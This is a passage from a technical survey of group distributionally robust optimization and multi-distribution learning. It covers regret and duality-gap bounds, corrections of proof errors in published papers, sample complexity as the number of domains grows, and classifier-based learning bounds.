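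The adversary needs a ghost as well, this time a mixture p_t that follows Hedge on the noise R_i(w_t) − ℓ_{t,i}, where ℓ_{t,i} is the sampled loss. This noise lies between −1 and 1, an interval twice as long as the one for losses, so the ghost's regret is at most twice Hedge's earlier bound. The model's ghost also adds twice the original bound, because its vectors can be twice as long. Noise therefore triples both regret bounds, and the expected duality gap satisfies

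E[gap] ≤ 3(√2·DG + √((ln m)/2))/√T

*A Unifying Perspective on Multi-Calibration* (2023) uses Nemirovski and colleagues' argument as a lemma for learners that choose mixtures and receive random losses.

Anyone who needs only a good w̄, without a q̄ to certify it, can leave out the model's ghost. Soma, Gatmiry and colleagues (2022), in *Near-Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, compare the model with a single point, the robust optimum w*. This point is a property of the problem and does not depend on the training run. The lowest achievable worst-case risk is the maximum of F(w*, q) over q, so it is at least F(w*, q_t) in every round. It follows that

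worst risk at w̄ − lowest achievable worst risk ≤ (Reg_q + Σ F(w_t, q_t) − Σ F(w*, q_t))/T

Because the gradients are unbiased and w* is fixed in advance, the model's share of the noise has zero expectation, and the model's term stays at √2·DG. Noise triples only the adversary's term, where the adversary must still be compared with the worst mixture in hindsight because that mixture depends on w̄.

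### From the average run to almost every run

A bound on the expected gap doesn't directly show how large the gap can be in an unlucky run. Markov's inequality gives a crude limit, since a non-negative quantity exceeds 20 times its expected value with a probability of at most 5%. But reducing this larger bound to the original level takes 400 times as many rounds.

Martingale concentration does much better. According to the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, if no step of a martingale is larger than c, the total after T steps exceeds c√(2T ln(1/δ)) with a probability of at most δ. The part of the noise with an expected value of zero, Σ e_t·(w_t − v_t), is a martingale. Both w_t and v_t are within √2·D of the starting point, so they are at most 2√2·D apart. Multiplying by the maximum length of e_t gives c = 4√2·DG, and the total is at most

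8DG√(T ln(1/δ))

with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Zhang and colleagues have the same extra term in their high-probability bound on the model's regret. For the adversary, each step of the martingale is at most 2, which gives 2√(2T ln(1/δ)).

To cover both players, we allow each a failure probability of δ/2. The gap is then at most the bound on its expected value plus

(8DG + 2√2)√(ln(2/δ)/T)

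Lowering δ from 5% to 0.1% raises this extra term by only 44%. The same change would make the whole bound 50 times as large under Markov's inequality.

The adversary's noise can also be bounded more simply, because only the m corners of the simplex matter. We can apply Azuma–Hoeffding to each domain separately with failure probability δ/m, so the probability that any of the m bounds fails is at most δ. This doesn't work directly for the model, because it has infinitely many possible comparators.

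### The theorem for group DRO

Zhang and colleagues apply Nemirovski and colleagues' general theorem to the procedure with one example per domain and round. They make four assumptions:

- The permitted set for w is convex, with size D as defined above.
- Every risk R_i is convex in w.
- The loss lies between 0 and 1 for every permitted w and every example.
- The gradient of the loss on any single example has a length of at most G.

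The step sizes are

η_w = D²√(8/(5T(D²G² + ln m))) and η_q = (ln m)√(8/(5T(D²G² + ln m)))

Under these conditions, the averages satisfy

E[gap] ≤ 2√(10(D²G² + ln m)/T)

and, with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

gap ≤ (8 + 2 ln(2/δ))√(10(D²G² + ln m)/T)

The theorem also allows other ways of measuring distance for w, with D and G redefined to match. Zhang and colleagues note that the fixed limits on losses and gradients can be replaced by conditions that make very large values rare. Logistic regression meets the assumptions if the inputs and parameters are bounded and the loss is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, but a neural network does not meet the convexity assumption.

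The table gives the number of rounds that guarantee a gap of 0.01 in the quadratic example, assuming the sampled losses and gradients stay within the same limits as the exact ones.

| Gradients | Guarantee | Source of the bound | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Always | Two regret bounds | 67,000 |
| Random | On average | Separate ghosts for w and q | 603,000 |
| Random | On average | Zhang and colleagues | 1.08 million |
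| Random | In 95% of runs | Ghosts and Azuma–Hoeffding | 12.2 million |
| Random | In 95% of runs | Zhang and colleagues | 63.7 million |

The bounds all shrink as 1/√T, but they differ by a factor of nearly 1,000. They are more useful for showing how the error depends on T, D, G and m than for deciding when to stop training. The error bound depends only mildly on m, since going from ten domains to a thousand triples ln m. However, each round uses m examples, so the amount of data grows faster with m than the number of rounds does.

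### Stopping at any time

The step sizes in the theorem depend on T, so the user has to choose the length of the run in advance, and the guarantee covers only the final averages. Zhang and colleagues also analyse an anytime version, whose step sizes shrink as training goes on:

η_{w,t} = D²√(2/(t(D²G² + ln m))) and η_{q,t} = (ln m)√(2/(t(D²G² + ln m)))

It returns weighted averages, in which each round counts in proportion to its step size. Both step sizes fall as 1/√t, so w̄ and q̄ use the same weights, which the cancellation of the shared sum requires. After any number of rounds t,

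E[gap] ≤ (5 + 3 ln t)√(D²G² + ln m)/(√2(√(t+1) − 1))

The high-probability version has the same order in t.

The additional logarithm comes from the squared step sizes. Multiplying the one-round inequality for gradient descent by η_t before summing makes the distances cancel as before:

Σ η_t g_t·(w_t − u) ≤ D² + (G²/2) Σ η_t²

If η_t is proportional to 1/√t, the sum of η_t² grows like 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/T, which is about ln T. The total weight Σ η_t grows like 2√T, and dividing by it leaves an error of order (ln T)/√T. In the quadratic example, the anytime bound after a million rounds is 0.054, compared with 0.010 when T is fixed in advance.

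For the model alone, plain averages would avoid the logarithm. Soma and colleagues bound the regret of gradient descent with shrinking steps by D²/(2η_T) + (G²/2)∑η_t, where D is the diameter of the permitted set, η_t is the step size at step t, and T is the last step. Both terms are of order √T. The same proof fails for Hedge because the relative entropy between two mixtures is unbounded when one of them gives a domain almost no weight.

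*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries* (2025) avoids this by using follow-the-regularised-leader, which computes each new w from the sum of all past gradients, with a penalty for moving away from the starting point. Because the penalty is always measured from the starting point, the bound does not include distances between later iterates. The bound is a constant divided by the latest step size, plus G²/2 times the sum of the step sizes. This is again of order √t if the step sizes fall as 1/√t. The proof handles noise by using the same kind of update for the ghost.

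### A batch used for too many rounds

The two published mistakes arose from attempts to use fewer than m examples per round. In *On-Demand Sampling* (NeurIPS 2022), Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao noticed that the two players need different amounts of data. One example from a domain drawn according to q_t gives the model an unbiased gradient, but the adversary needs a loss from every domain. Their algorithm therefore drew a fresh example for the model in every round and reused one batch of m examples for the adversary over m rounds, for a total of about two examples per round.

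They called the batch "globally unbiased" because its average loss is correct for any w chosen independently of it. Reusing a batch correlates the noise in neighbouring rounds, so they split the rounds into several interleaved sequences, none of which used the same batch twice, and treated each sequence as a martingale.

That still requires each noise term to have an expected value of zero. Zhang and colleagues showed that this condition can fail from the third round of each batch onward, because the batch influences the mixture in the second round and the mixture influences w in the third. The algorithm is then evaluating w on examples that helped determine it.

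A case with three domains shows the bias. On two of them the loss is always (1−w)/2. On the third, domain A, it is (1−yw)/2, where y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, so A's risk is 0.5 for every w. Start at w = 0.5 with equal weights, η_w = 0.3 and η_q = 1, and let the model use exact gradients:

1. In the first round, w moves to 0.6 whatever y is. If y = 1, all three losses are 0.25 and the weights stay equal. If y = −1, A's loss is 0.75 and its weight rises to 0.452.
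2. In the second round, w moves to 0.7 if y = 1, but only to 0.682 if y = −1, because A's extra weight takes some away from the domains that push w upwards.
3. In the third round, the old example gives A a loss of 0.15 if y = 1 and 0.841 if y = −1. The average is 0.4956.

A fresh example would give 0.5 on average. The bias here is small, but it has a consistent direction, so more data does not average it away. A proof would have to show that such errors stay small over the whole run, which the martingale argument can't do.

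Haghtalab and colleagues changed the algorithm in a second version of their paper, posted in February 2023. They wrote that the new version corrects "a minor mistake in Lemma 3.1", the lemma about reusing the batch. According to Zhang and colleagues, who had pointed out the problem, the revised adversary uses a bandit algorithm, which can learn from the loss of a single sampled domain. The abstract still includes the original claim about how much data the method needs.

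The same caution applies when training passes over a stored dataset several times. Random draws from the stored examples still give unbiased estimates of the average loss on that dataset, so the theorem covers the training loss. It does not cover the expected loss on fresh examples, because w already depends on the stored ones.

### A comparator fixed in advance

Soma and colleagues had also used a bandit method for the adversary, and the first version of their paper stated a bound on the worst-case risk. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that the analysis showed the expected value of F(w̄, q) − F(w, q̄) to be of order √(m/T) only for comparators w and q that do not depend on the run.

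The straight-line example shows that a small expected difference for every fixed pair (w, q) does not guarantee a small duality gap. Its risks are (1+w)/2 on A and (1−w)/2 on B. Suppose an algorithm returns w̄ = 1 or w̄ = −1 with equal probability, and always returns equal weights as q̄. For any fixed q, the expected value of F(w̄, q) is 0.5, and F(w, q̄) is 0.5 for every w, so the expected value of F(w̄, q) − F(w, q̄) is zero for every fixed pair. Yet in every run one of the domains has a risk of 1, and the duality gap is 0.5. The maximum over q has to be taken before the expectation, because the worst mixture depends on which w̄ the algorithm returns.

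This mistake is easy to make because many regret theorems assume an oblivious environment, where the losses do not depend on the player's earlier choices. The best choice in hindsight is then fixed, so a bound for fixed comparators is enough. But in group DRO, the adversary's choices change the model, and the model determines the adversary's later losses.

A ghost iterate does not directly fix this proof, because the noise in the loss estimates has no useful upper bound. When the method samples only one domain, it keeps the estimate unbiased by dividing the sampled loss by the probability of picking that domain. If that probability is 0.001, the estimate is a thousand times the loss. Zhang and colleagues accept a small bias to make the estimates less variable.

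In January 2025, Soma and colleagues posted a revision that changed "Optimal" in the title to "Near-Optimal". The theorem for their general algorithm now compares w̄ only with the mixture q* at a saddle point, as do the theorems for the versions based on Tsallis entropy, an alternative to the entropy penalty in Hedge. For the full worst-case bound, they replaced the adversary's method with EXP3P, a bandit algorithm whose regret guarantee holds even when the losses depend on its earlier choices. The new bound is larger by a factor of √(log m), so it no longer matches their lower bound exactly. Its theorem states explicit constants, but the proof uses the regret bound for EXP3P only up to an unspecified constant. The logarithm may be unavoidable with this approach, because Zhang and colleagues cite a conjecture that Tsallis entropy cannot remove it in bandit problems where the losses depend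 on earlier choices.

How useful the weaker guarantee is depends on the curvature of the risks. In both the quadratic and straight-line examples, q* is an equal mixture. In the quadratic example, the error at q* is (w̄ − 0.5)², so a small error means w̄ is close to the robust optimum. In the straight-line example, the error at q* is zero for every w̄, so the theorem would hold for any output.

Soma and colleagues tested their two algorithms on convex losses by training linear models to predict income on the Adult dataset, with six groups defined by race and gender. Both algorithms converged faster than Sagawa and colleagues' method, and the excess worst-group loss of their averaged iterates fell at roughly T^(−1/2). The Tsallis version, which now has only the weaker guarantee, reached an excess of 0.0001 within a million rounds, faster than the theoretical rate.

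## How does the cost grow with the number of domains?

The proven bounds on the number of examples needed to bring the worst-domain risk within ε of the best achievable value grow roughly in proportion to m or m², depending on how the program chooses which domains to sample. They grow with m because the adversary has to track the losses on all m domains, whereas one example from a domain drawn from q is enough to update the model.

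### The size of the estimates

Sagawa and colleagues' theorem covers uniform sampling, where each round draws one of the m domains with equal probability and takes one example from it. Each domain is drawn with probability 1/m, so the estimates are multiplied by m to keep them unbiased. When domain i is drawn, the gradient estimate is m q_i g_i, and the loss estimate is mℓ_i for that domain and zero for the rest. Both can be m times as large as the quantities they estimate. The error bound is proportional to the largest possible size, so it also rises by a factor of m, and offsetting that increase takes m² times as many rounds. The total is of order m²(log m)/ε² examples.

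Sampling one example from every domain in each round keeps the gradient estimate within G and each loss estimate within 1. Each round then uses m examples, but the number of rounds grows only with log m, so the total number of examples is of order m(log m)/ε².

For eight domains with DG = 1, Zhang and colleagues' bound on the expected gap falls to ε = 0.1 after about 12,300 rounds, or 98,500 examples. Uniform sampling uses one example per round but needs 64 times as many rounds, or 788,000 examples. The table extends the calculation to more domains and adds a bandit method that draws one domain per round from q.

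| Domains | Uniform sampling | One example from every domain | One domain drawn from q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 788,000 | 98,500 | 64,700 |
| 100 | 224 million | 2.24 million | 734,000 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 billion | 31.6 million | 8.57 million |

The last two columns have the same order in m, and much of the difference between them comes from the proofs. The previous section's bound, which uses separate ghost iterates, reduces 98,500 to 42,700, below the bandit figure. The bandit method has a real advantage when DG is large, because it doesn't use m examples for each model update. It needs on the order of (D²G² + m log m)/ε² examples, compared with m(D²G² + log m)/ε² for sampling every domain. With eight domains and DG = 10, the bound is 431,000 examples for the bandit method and 3.27 million for sampling every domain, or 1.66 million with the tighter proof.

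The m² bound for uniform sampling is also pessimistic. The loss estimate is m times too large only once in m rounds, so its average square is m times the squared loss, not m² times. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Ball Oracle Acceleration*, Carmon and Hausler (2022) weight each domain's squared estimate by its current share q_i in their analysis. They also clip the estimates, cutting off unusually large values. This reduces the bound to order m(log m)/ε², although Zhang and colleagues note that the result holds only on average over runs.

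Soma and colleagues compared their bandit sampling methods with Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm on synthetic classification problems with 10, 50 and 100 groups. Each group had its own true classifier and 10% of its labels flipped. The bandit methods reached lower worst-group losses sooner, and their advantage grew with the number of groups. Three group counts are too few to tell whether the cost of Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm grows as m².

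### Learning from one domain at a time

In a bandit problem, a gambler repeatedly picks one of several slot machines and sees only that machine's payoff. An adversary that samples one domain per round likewise observes only that domain's loss. The standard bandit algorithm, Exp3, runs Hedge on the unbiased estimates from the previous section, which are ℓ_i/q_i for the sampled domain and zero for the others.

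Exp3's expected regret is of order √(mT log m), compared with √(T log m) for an adversary that sees all the losses. The extra factor of √m means that Exp3 needs m times as many rounds to reach the same average regret, but each round uses one example instead of m, so the total number of examples stays the same.

These estimates can be very large for domains with small weights, so Exp3's results vary widely between runs. Soma and colleagues point out that the variance of its regret can be of order T², so a single run can have high regret even though the average regret is low.

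Zhang and colleagues use a variant called Exp3-IX, where IX stands for implicit exploration. It works with 1 − ℓ instead of the loss and adds a small constant γ to the denominator. The estimate for the sampled domain is

(1 − ℓ_i)/(q_i + γ)

and the estimate for every other domain is zero. The update multiplies each weight by the exponential of −η_q times its estimate and then rescales the weights to sum to one. The settings are η_q = √((ln m)/(mT)) and γ = η_q/2, which makes γ about 0.001 in the example with eight domains. The table shows the effect on a domain whose loss is always 0.5, so that a correct estimate of 1 − ℓ would average 0.5.

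| Weight q_i | Average without γ | Variance without γ | Average with γ | Variance with γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 0.495 | 2.21 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 250 | 0.25 | 62 |
| 0.0001 | 0.5 | 2,500 | 0.045 | 21 |

The bias is large only for domains that the adversary almost never samples. Weighted by q_i, the domains' biases sum to at most mγ per round, or 0.008 here. The bias also helps with exploration. Underestimating 1 − ℓ means overestimating the loss, which gives neglected domains slightly more weight, so the adversary samples them more often without a separate exploration rule.

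Controlling the variance lets Zhang and colleagues bound the gap in almost every run, even though the model reacts to the adversary's earlier choices. For the eight-domain example, the bound guarantees a gap of at most 0.1 in 95% of runs after about 208,000 examples.

### A few domains per round

One example per round makes poor use of hardware that can process many at once. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries* allows any number r of examples per round, and r can change as training goes on. One domain comes from q and the other r − 1 come uniformly from the remaining domains. The chance of observing domain i is

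q_i + (1 − q_i)(r − 1)/(m − 1)

and the algorithm divides by this instead of q_i. With eight domains and two examples per round, even a domain with almost no weight has a one-in-seven chance of appearing, so no estimate can exceed 7. The implicit-exploration term is then unnecessary, and the algorithm uses it only in rounds with a single example.

For a fixed r, the error after t rounds is of order √(m(log m)/(rt)). Since t rounds use rt examples, reaching error ε takes on the order of m(log m)/ε² examples for every r, and larger rounds save only time. In tests on a synthetic dataset and a diabetes dataset with r varying at random, a method limited to one example per round took about 6 to 13 times as long as the flexible method to reach the same worst-group risk. Another test used online comments in 16 groups to train a linear classifier on features from a fixed language model. The flexible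 method reached a worst-group risk of 0.64 in 7.0 seconds with 102,000 examples, while the one-example method took 78.8 seconds and 120,000 examples. At the easier target of 0.68, the flexible method was eight times as fast but used 13% more examples.

The data may also sit on separate machines with no central coordinator. Bai, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization over Decentralized Networks*, prove an error of order √((log m)/T) after T update rounds for the model each machine holds. Earlier guarantees in this setting were for an objective with an added regularisation term and applied to the average of all the machines' models, which no single machine holds.

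### The lower bound and the remaining logarithm

Soma and colleagues proved that every algorithm needs at least order (G²D² + m)/ε² examples on some convex problem with bounded losses. The G²D² part already applies to ordinary training on one domain. The m part comes from a problem where the algorithm has to look for a small difference that could be in almost any domain:

1. Let w lie between 0 and 1. On domains 1 to m − 1 the risk is ½ + δ(1−w), and on the last domain it is ½ + δw. Every loss includes a fair coin toss, so one example reveals little about the risk. The robust optimum is w = ½.
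2. Now change one of the first m − 1 domains by making its coin land on 1 with probability ½ + δ. The risk there rises by δ, and the robust optimum moves to w = 1.
3. No w is good for both versions. The best compromise is w = ¾, which is δ/4 above the optimum in each.
4. Telling the two coins apart takes order 1/δ² tosses. The changed domain could be any of m − 1, so an algorithm that spends much less than m/δ² examples will leave at least one domain without enough tosses.

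The upper bounds exceed this by a factor of log m, which is about 2 for eight domains and 7 for a thousand. It is still unclear whether the factor is necessary.

Soma and colleagues tried to remove the ln m factor by using Tsallis entropy. Hedge adds η_q times the estimated loss to ln q_i. The Tsallis update subtracts the same amount from 1/√q_i, then shifts the result by the same constant for every domain so that the weights sum to one. In the regret bound for Hedge, the penalty for distance contributes a factor of ln m under the square root and the noise contributes a factor of m, so the regret is of order √(Tm ln m). With Tsallis entropy, each contributes a factor of √m under the square root, so the regret is of order √(Tm).

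As the previous section explained, however, the improved bound holds only against a mixture fixed in advance, and Tsallis entropy may not remove the logarithm for the worst mixture. Sampling every domain doesn't avoid the problem either, because even an adversary that sees all the losses can't achieve regret of a better order than √(T log m) when the losses are arbitrary. In group DRO the losses aren't arbitrary, since they come from one convex problem, so a proof that used this fact might still remove the logarithm.

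### When only a few domains are hard

The lower bound relies on the m domains having nearly equal risks. *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Nguyen, Mehta and Guzmán, 2024) studies problems where the risks are further apart. A problem is (λ, β)-sparse if, at every permitted w, there is a set of at most β domains whose risks are all at least λ higher than those of the other domains. The set can change with w, but the adversary has to consider at most β domains at a time.

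Their algorithm first draws a fixed set of examples from every domain. In each round it uses these to estimate the risks at the current w, sorts the domains from highest to lowest, and cuts the list at the first gap of at least 0.7λ. The domains above the cut are active. The adversary chooses among them with a "sleeping bandit" algorithm, which handles options that are unavailable in some rounds. For a model with d parameters and a failure probability of δ, the total cost is of order

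md ln(GDm/δ)/λ² + (D²G² + β) ln(m/δ)/ε²

The number of domains now multiplies 1/λ² instead of 1/ε², apart from a logarithm. A lower bound of order (D²G² + β)/ε² shows that the second term is nearly optimal.

The first term can be very large. With eight domains, one parameter, DG = 1, λ = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires about 11 million initial examples from each domain, while the ordinary methods reach ε = 0.1 with under 100,000 in total. The guarantee is therefore an improvement only when ε is far smaller than λ. The algorithm also requires λ as an input. One version finds a good value automatically and adds a factor of ln(1/ε), but it must search a fine grid over the whole parameter space, which is impractical for large models. A version that needs less computation starts at λ = 1 and halves it whenever the active set has more than about ln m domains.

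In their experiments on the Adult income dataset, with ten groups defined by race and gender and five input features, the more efficient version needed far less data than the theory suggests. The algorithm used roughly 36,000 examples to select λ = 1/512, and its active sets contained at most three groups. It got within 0.00004 of the optimum with well under 400,000 examples, while Zhang and colleagues' method had difficulty getting that close with nearly a million.

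More than 60% of the algorithm's draws came from one group of 186 women in a dataset of 48,842 people. In a run of 400,000 draws, that would be about 1,300 draws per woman. The savings are therefore in computation on a stored dataset. Collecting that many new examples from such a small group would be much harder.

It is also unclear how often real problems meet the condition. Domains whose risks are equal at some w have to be in the same set, and robust training tends to equalise the highest risks. In the experiment, the active sets were small around the optimum, but the theorem requires them to be small at every w. Nguyen and colleagues would like to relax this requirement, but expect that a proof would need the last iterate to converge.

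### Unequal amounts of data

The bounds so far assume that the algorithm can draw unlimited examples from any domain. Suppose instead that only n_i examples are available from domain i, with n_1 the largest and n_m the smallest. The simplest approach is to take one example from every domain per round and stop when the smallest domain runs out. The error on every domain is then of order √((log m)/n_m), and most of the data from the larger domains goes unused.

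Zhang and colleagues propose running for n_1 rounds and including domain i in each round with probability p_i = n_i/n_1, so that each domain uses its budget on average. Dividing the estimates by p_i would keep them unbiased but could make them n_1/n_m times as large, and the resulting error is larger than with the simple approach. They therefore leave out the correction, which changes the objective to the largest p_i R_i(w). They call this weighted group DRO.

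Another of their methods uses mini-batches. For every example from the smallest domain, it takes n_i/n_m examples from domain i and averages them, so larger domains have less noisy estimates. It also uses weights p_i, with different values. Its update is a type of extragradient update, whose error depends on the noise in the gradients instead of their maximum size. This requires smooth risks. The table compares the rates for three domains with different budgets, ignoring constants and logarithms.

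| Method | 1,000,000 examples | 100,000 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop when the smallest domain runs out | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Random inclusion, corrected by 1/p_i | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Random inclusion, uncorrected | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Mini-batches | 0.0011 | 0.0033 | 0.0101 |

The errors in the last two rows are relative to different targets, so mini-batches may not be the best choice even though they help the larger domains and barely hurt the smallest. The guarantee compares R_i with p*/p_i, where p* is the lowest achievable value of the weighted objective. This target is higher for domains with less data. The smallest domain's target is 100 times the largest domain's with uncorrected random inclusion, and about 9 times with the mini-batch weights. This matters little if one model can achieve a risk close to zero on every domain, because p* is then also close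 to zero. Otherwise the weighting allows higher risk on small domains, which are often the ones that robust training is supposed to protect.

### A fixed dataset

When all the data are already stored, the program can compute exact gradients from time to time, and variance reduction uses them to correct the noisy ones. *Efficient Algorithms for Empirical Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* does this with an algorithm called ALEG. It regularly saves a snapshot of w and q and computes the full gradient there over the whole dataset. In each step after that, it draws one example from every domain, computes the gradient on those examples at both the current point and the snapshot, and uses

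gradient at the current point − gradient at the snapshot + full gradient at the snapshot

The first two terms use the same examples, so their noise largely cancels when the current point is close to the snapshot. The estimate stays unbiased, and its noise shrinks as training converges.

With an average of n̄ examples per domain and smooth losses, ALEG needs on the order of m√(n̄ ln m)/ε gradient computations, compared with m(ln m)/ε² for the ordinary method. ALEG needs fewer once ε is below about √((ln m)/n̄). For 100 domains with 500 examples each, that threshold is about 0.1, ignoring constants, and at ε = 0.01 ALEG would need about a tenth as many computations. Drawing from every domain in each step also reduces the number of computations by a factor of √m compared with earlier variance-reduction methods, which treated the data as one long list.

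In an experiment, ALEG trained a linear classifier on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes and 500 training images per class. Each class served as a domain. ALEG reduced the worst-class loss faster than three competing methods did, on both training and test images.

Carmon and Hausler give a method for stored data in which the main terms of the evaluation count don't depend on the number of domains. They replace the maximum over domains with a smooth approximation, and repeatedly minimise it within a small ball around the current point, where no domain's loss can change much. For N stored examples in total, the method needs on the order of N/ε^(2/3) + 1/ε² evaluations, up to logarithmic factors. This is fewer than the m/ε² of the game-based methods when the number of domains, m, is well above Nε^(4/3). For 50,000 examples, that threshold is about 108 domains at ε = 0.01 and 2,300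 at ε = 0.1. The method is therefore most useful with very many domains, which may overlap, and every example can even be its own domain. However, the evaluation count leaves out some of the work. The ALEG researchers point out that a version for smooth losses also relies on repeated bisection searches, which require a lot of computation.

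## How much data does a class of predictors need, and how often must the mixture be revised?

In multi-distribution learning, the learner seeks a classifier whose worst-domain error is close to that of the best classifier in a fixed class. It can choose which domain to sample next based on the examples it has already seen. Error rates are not convex in a classifier's parameters, so the previous section's sample counts for convex losses do not apply. The best methods still need a similar number of examples, roughly the number needed to learn one domain plus the number needed to test one classifier on all m domains.

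### Learning once and testing m times

Suppose each classifier gives every input one of two labels. A class of classifiers shatters a set of points if it contains a classifier for every possible labelling of those points. The VC dimension d of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters. Straight lines in the plane can split the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but they can't split any four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3.

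A class with a small VC dimension behaves like a finite one on any sample, even if it is infinite. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class with d = 3 can label 100 points in at most 166,751 of the roughly 10^30 possible ways. Learning one domain to within ε of the lowest error rate in the class takes on the order of d/ε² examples, or d/ε if some classifier in the class makes no mistakes. These sample sizes, like the others for classifiers below, leave out constants and logarithms.

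The learner's highest error rate across the m domains must be within ε of OPT, the lowest such rate that any classifier in the class achieves. *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) points out that the learner doesn't know beforehand how hard each domain is. If it fixes its sample sizes in advance, it therefore has to take enough examples from every domain to handle that domain being the hard one, which requires order dm/ε² examples in total.

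An adaptive learner can train on a mixture, test the result on every domain, and move weight to the domains with high error. Testing one fixed classifier takes only about 1/ε² examples per domain, regardless of d. The best adaptive methods need order (d + m)/ε² examples in total, which matches the lower bound. For d = 100, m = 50 and ε = 0.05, that is about 60,000 examples instead of 2 million.

### From halving to reusing samples

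Blum, Haghtalab, Procaccia and Qiao began this line of work in 2017 with the case where a perfect classifier exists. Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning*, describe their method, which works roughly as follows:

1. Train a classifier on an equal mixture of the remaining domains until its average error is at most ε/2.
2. Test it on each domain. At most half of the domains can have an error above ε, because otherwise the average would exceed ε/2.
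3. Set aside the domains that pass, and repeat with the rest.

About log m repetitions produce a good classifier for every domain, using on the order of (d + m)/ε examples. If no perfect classifier exists, the argument in step 2 fails because a classifier can have an average error close to OPT by doing much better than OPT on some domains and much worse on others.

In 2022, Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao handled the general case as a game between a learner and an adversary. For a class of N classifiers, their method needs order (log N + m)/ε² examples. For an infinite class, it must first find a finite set of representatives, which takes another dm/ε examples, or 100,000 in the example above. In 2023, Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao avoided this term but introduced a term of d/ε⁴, which is 16 million in the example. They posed the remaining gap as an open problem.

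Hedge needs about 1/ε² rounds, each with a new mixture. Drawing (d + m)/ε² fresh examples every round requires (d + m)/ε⁴ in total, or 24 million in the example. Two independent solutions to this problem appeared in late 2023.

*The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (Peng, 2023) reduces the number of rounds by limiting the width of the losses, the difference between the highest and lowest domain losses in a round. Hedge's regret is proportional to this width. The method first discards classifiers that do badly on the current mixture, or on any set of domains that makes up at least half of it. It then runs the original algorithm on the remaining classifiers with a looser target of √ε instead of ε. This takes only (d + m)/ε² samples and ensures that no domain's error exceeds OPT + √ε. The method treats any domain error below OPT − √ε as equal to OPT − √ε, so the width is at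 most 2√ε. The discarding step keeps this adjustment from raising the mixture's average loss too much. Hedge then needs only 1/ε rounds, and the improved algorithm can replace the original one in the next stage.

| Stage | Target of the inner run | Rounds of Hedge | Total examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 1/ε² | (d + m)/ε⁴ |
| First | ε^(1/2) | 1/ε | (d + m)/ε³ |
| Second | ε^(2/3) | 1/ε^(2/3) | (d + m)/ε^(8/3) |
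| Third | ε^(3/4) | 1/ε^(1/2) | (d + m)/ε^(5/2) |

The exponent approaches 2 as the stages continue. What remains is a factor that grows more slowly than any power of m/ε.

Zhang, Zhan and colleagues keep all 1/ε² rounds but reuse the examples. The number of examples their method stores from a domain depends on the highest weight that domain has had so far, and the method draws more only when the weight rises well above this peak. The total number of examples is therefore proportional to the sum of the domains' peak weights. If every domain took all the weight at some point, this sum would be m and most of the saving would disappear. They prove that the sum grows only logarithmically by analyzing how Hedge's weights can move. Their method accesses the class only through ordinary training, whereas Peng's takes exponential time.

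Zhang and Zhou cover both cases with a single bound, (d + m)(OPT + ε)/ε². In the example, the bound gives 3,000 examples when OPT is zero and 6,000 when it is 0.05.

### Random and fixed classifiers

For convex losses, training can return the average of the parameters it visited. Classifiers cannot be averaged this way, so the optimal methods return a probability distribution over many classifiers from the class. A classifier drawn from this distribution has an expected error of at most OPT + ε on each domain.

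*Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning* (Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) gives an example that shows how little this guarantees for any single classifier. Each of m domains contains a single input, different from those of the other domains, and the correct label is always 1. Classifier i is wrong on domain i and right everywhere else. Drawing a classifier at random for every prediction gives an error of 1/m on every domain, or 2% with 50 domains. Drawing one classifier and using it for all predictions gives an error of 100% on one domain.

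A majority vote of these classifiers would be right on every domain, but it may not belong to the class. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, finding a single classifier within the class can take on the order of dm/ε² examples, so adaptive sampling loses its advantage.

A fixed classifier from outside the class might need less data, but Larsen and colleagues show that computing one can be hard. Their proof uses the problem of colouring n points with two colours so that each of n given subsets is split as evenly as possible. It is hard to tell whether a perfectly even colouring exists, even given a guarantee that if none does, every colouring leaves some subset unbalanced by at least a constant times √n.

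The proof turns each subset into two domains with the same inputs, one with every label +1 and the other with every label −1. A fixed classifier's predictions colour each point one of two colours, and its errors on the two domains add up to 1. Both errors are ½ only if the colouring splits the subset evenly. A fast learner that returned a near-optimal fixed classifier would therefore solve the colouring problem. Tossing a coin for every prediction gives an error of ½ on every domain without solving the colouring problem.

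With three points and the subsets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}, two of the points must have the same colour, so every fixed classifier has an error of 1 on some domain.

The hardness result holds even if the learner knows all the distributions and ordinary training is fast. It assumes that fast randomised algorithms can't solve every problem in NP, which most computer scientists believe. It also relies on domains that disagree about the label of the same input. If the label probabilities for each input are the same in every domain, and the set of inputs is finite, Larsen and colleagues can efficiently convert a random classifier into a fixed one. For each input, their method draws one classifier and permanently adopts its label. The errors average out over many inputs, and the method separately handles inputs common enough to upset the average. The conversion needs about m/ε² more examples,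 which doesn't change the order of the total.

### How many rounds of sampling are necessary

Adaptive sampling slows data collection, because each batch must wait for the results of the previous one. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao, 2025) studies how many batches, or rounds, a learner needs.

If a perfect classifier exists, their algorithm uses r rounds and order (d m^(2/r) + m)/ε examples. It is a form of boosting, which combines imperfect classifiers by majority vote. In each round, the algorithm trains a classifier on the current mixture, tests it on every domain, and raises the weights of the domains where the classifier fails. For the vote to work on all m domains, the failing domains can have at most about m^(−2/r) of the weight in each round. This limit is lower with fewer rounds, so each classifier needs a lower error on the mixture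 and therefore more examples.

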